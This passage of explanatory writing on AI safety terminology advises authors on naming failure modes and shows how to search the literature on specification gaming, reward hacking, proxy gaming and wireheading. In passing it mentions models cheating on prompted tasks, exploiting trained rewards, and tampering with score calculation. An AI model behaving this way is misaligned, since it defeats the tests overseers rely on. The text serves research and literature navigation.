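Before proposing a name, an author can compare it with the closest existing label and look for a case that only one of them covers. If there is one, the author should ask whether an engineer would treat that case differently. "Task gaming" passes this test because a model can cheat on a prompt even if its training never rewarded cheating, and repairing the training reward may then do nothing. "Capability misgeneralization", the name in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* for incompetence in new situations, does not clearly pass. "Capability failure" already covers nearly the same cases, and the repairs are the same, though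 the newer name pairs neatly with "goal misgeneralization".

If no such case turns up, the author should use the old term and add a qualifying phrase where necessary, such as "reward hacking during training". If the new name passes, the abstract should include the older names so that keyword searches find the paper. The definition should come with one case that fits and one that narrowly fails to fit, because people drop those details when they shorten it.

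### A search for readers

A reader who comes across "specification gaming" in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) and wants to find other work on it can start with where the term is defined. A footnote there quotes Krakovna and colleagues' definition and lists related terms, including "proxy gaming", "reward gaming" and "side effects".

Related terms aren't always synonyms, so the next step is to try each one on a simple case. "Proxy gaming" and "reward gaming" both fit the scanning robot. "Side effects" fits the box-carrying robot better, because its reward ignores the vase and doesn't favour breaking it, so a reader would need to search for that term separately.

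The reader can then add names from other periods. "Wireheading" and "perverse instantiation" will find older work, though "wireheading" will mostly bring up tampering. "Reward hacking" and "goal misspecification" will find more recent papers. Spelling matters too, at least for the other family of labels: the 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues contains both "misgeneralization" and "misgeneralisation", and some search tools treat them as different words. A reasonable first search would be:

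"specification gaming" OR "reward hacking" OR "reward gaming" OR "proxy gaming" OR "goal misspecification"

Studies of different failures use the same name. Readers can tell them apart by checking whether the system exploited the reward it was trained on, cheated on a task in its prompt, or interfered with the machinery that calculates the score.
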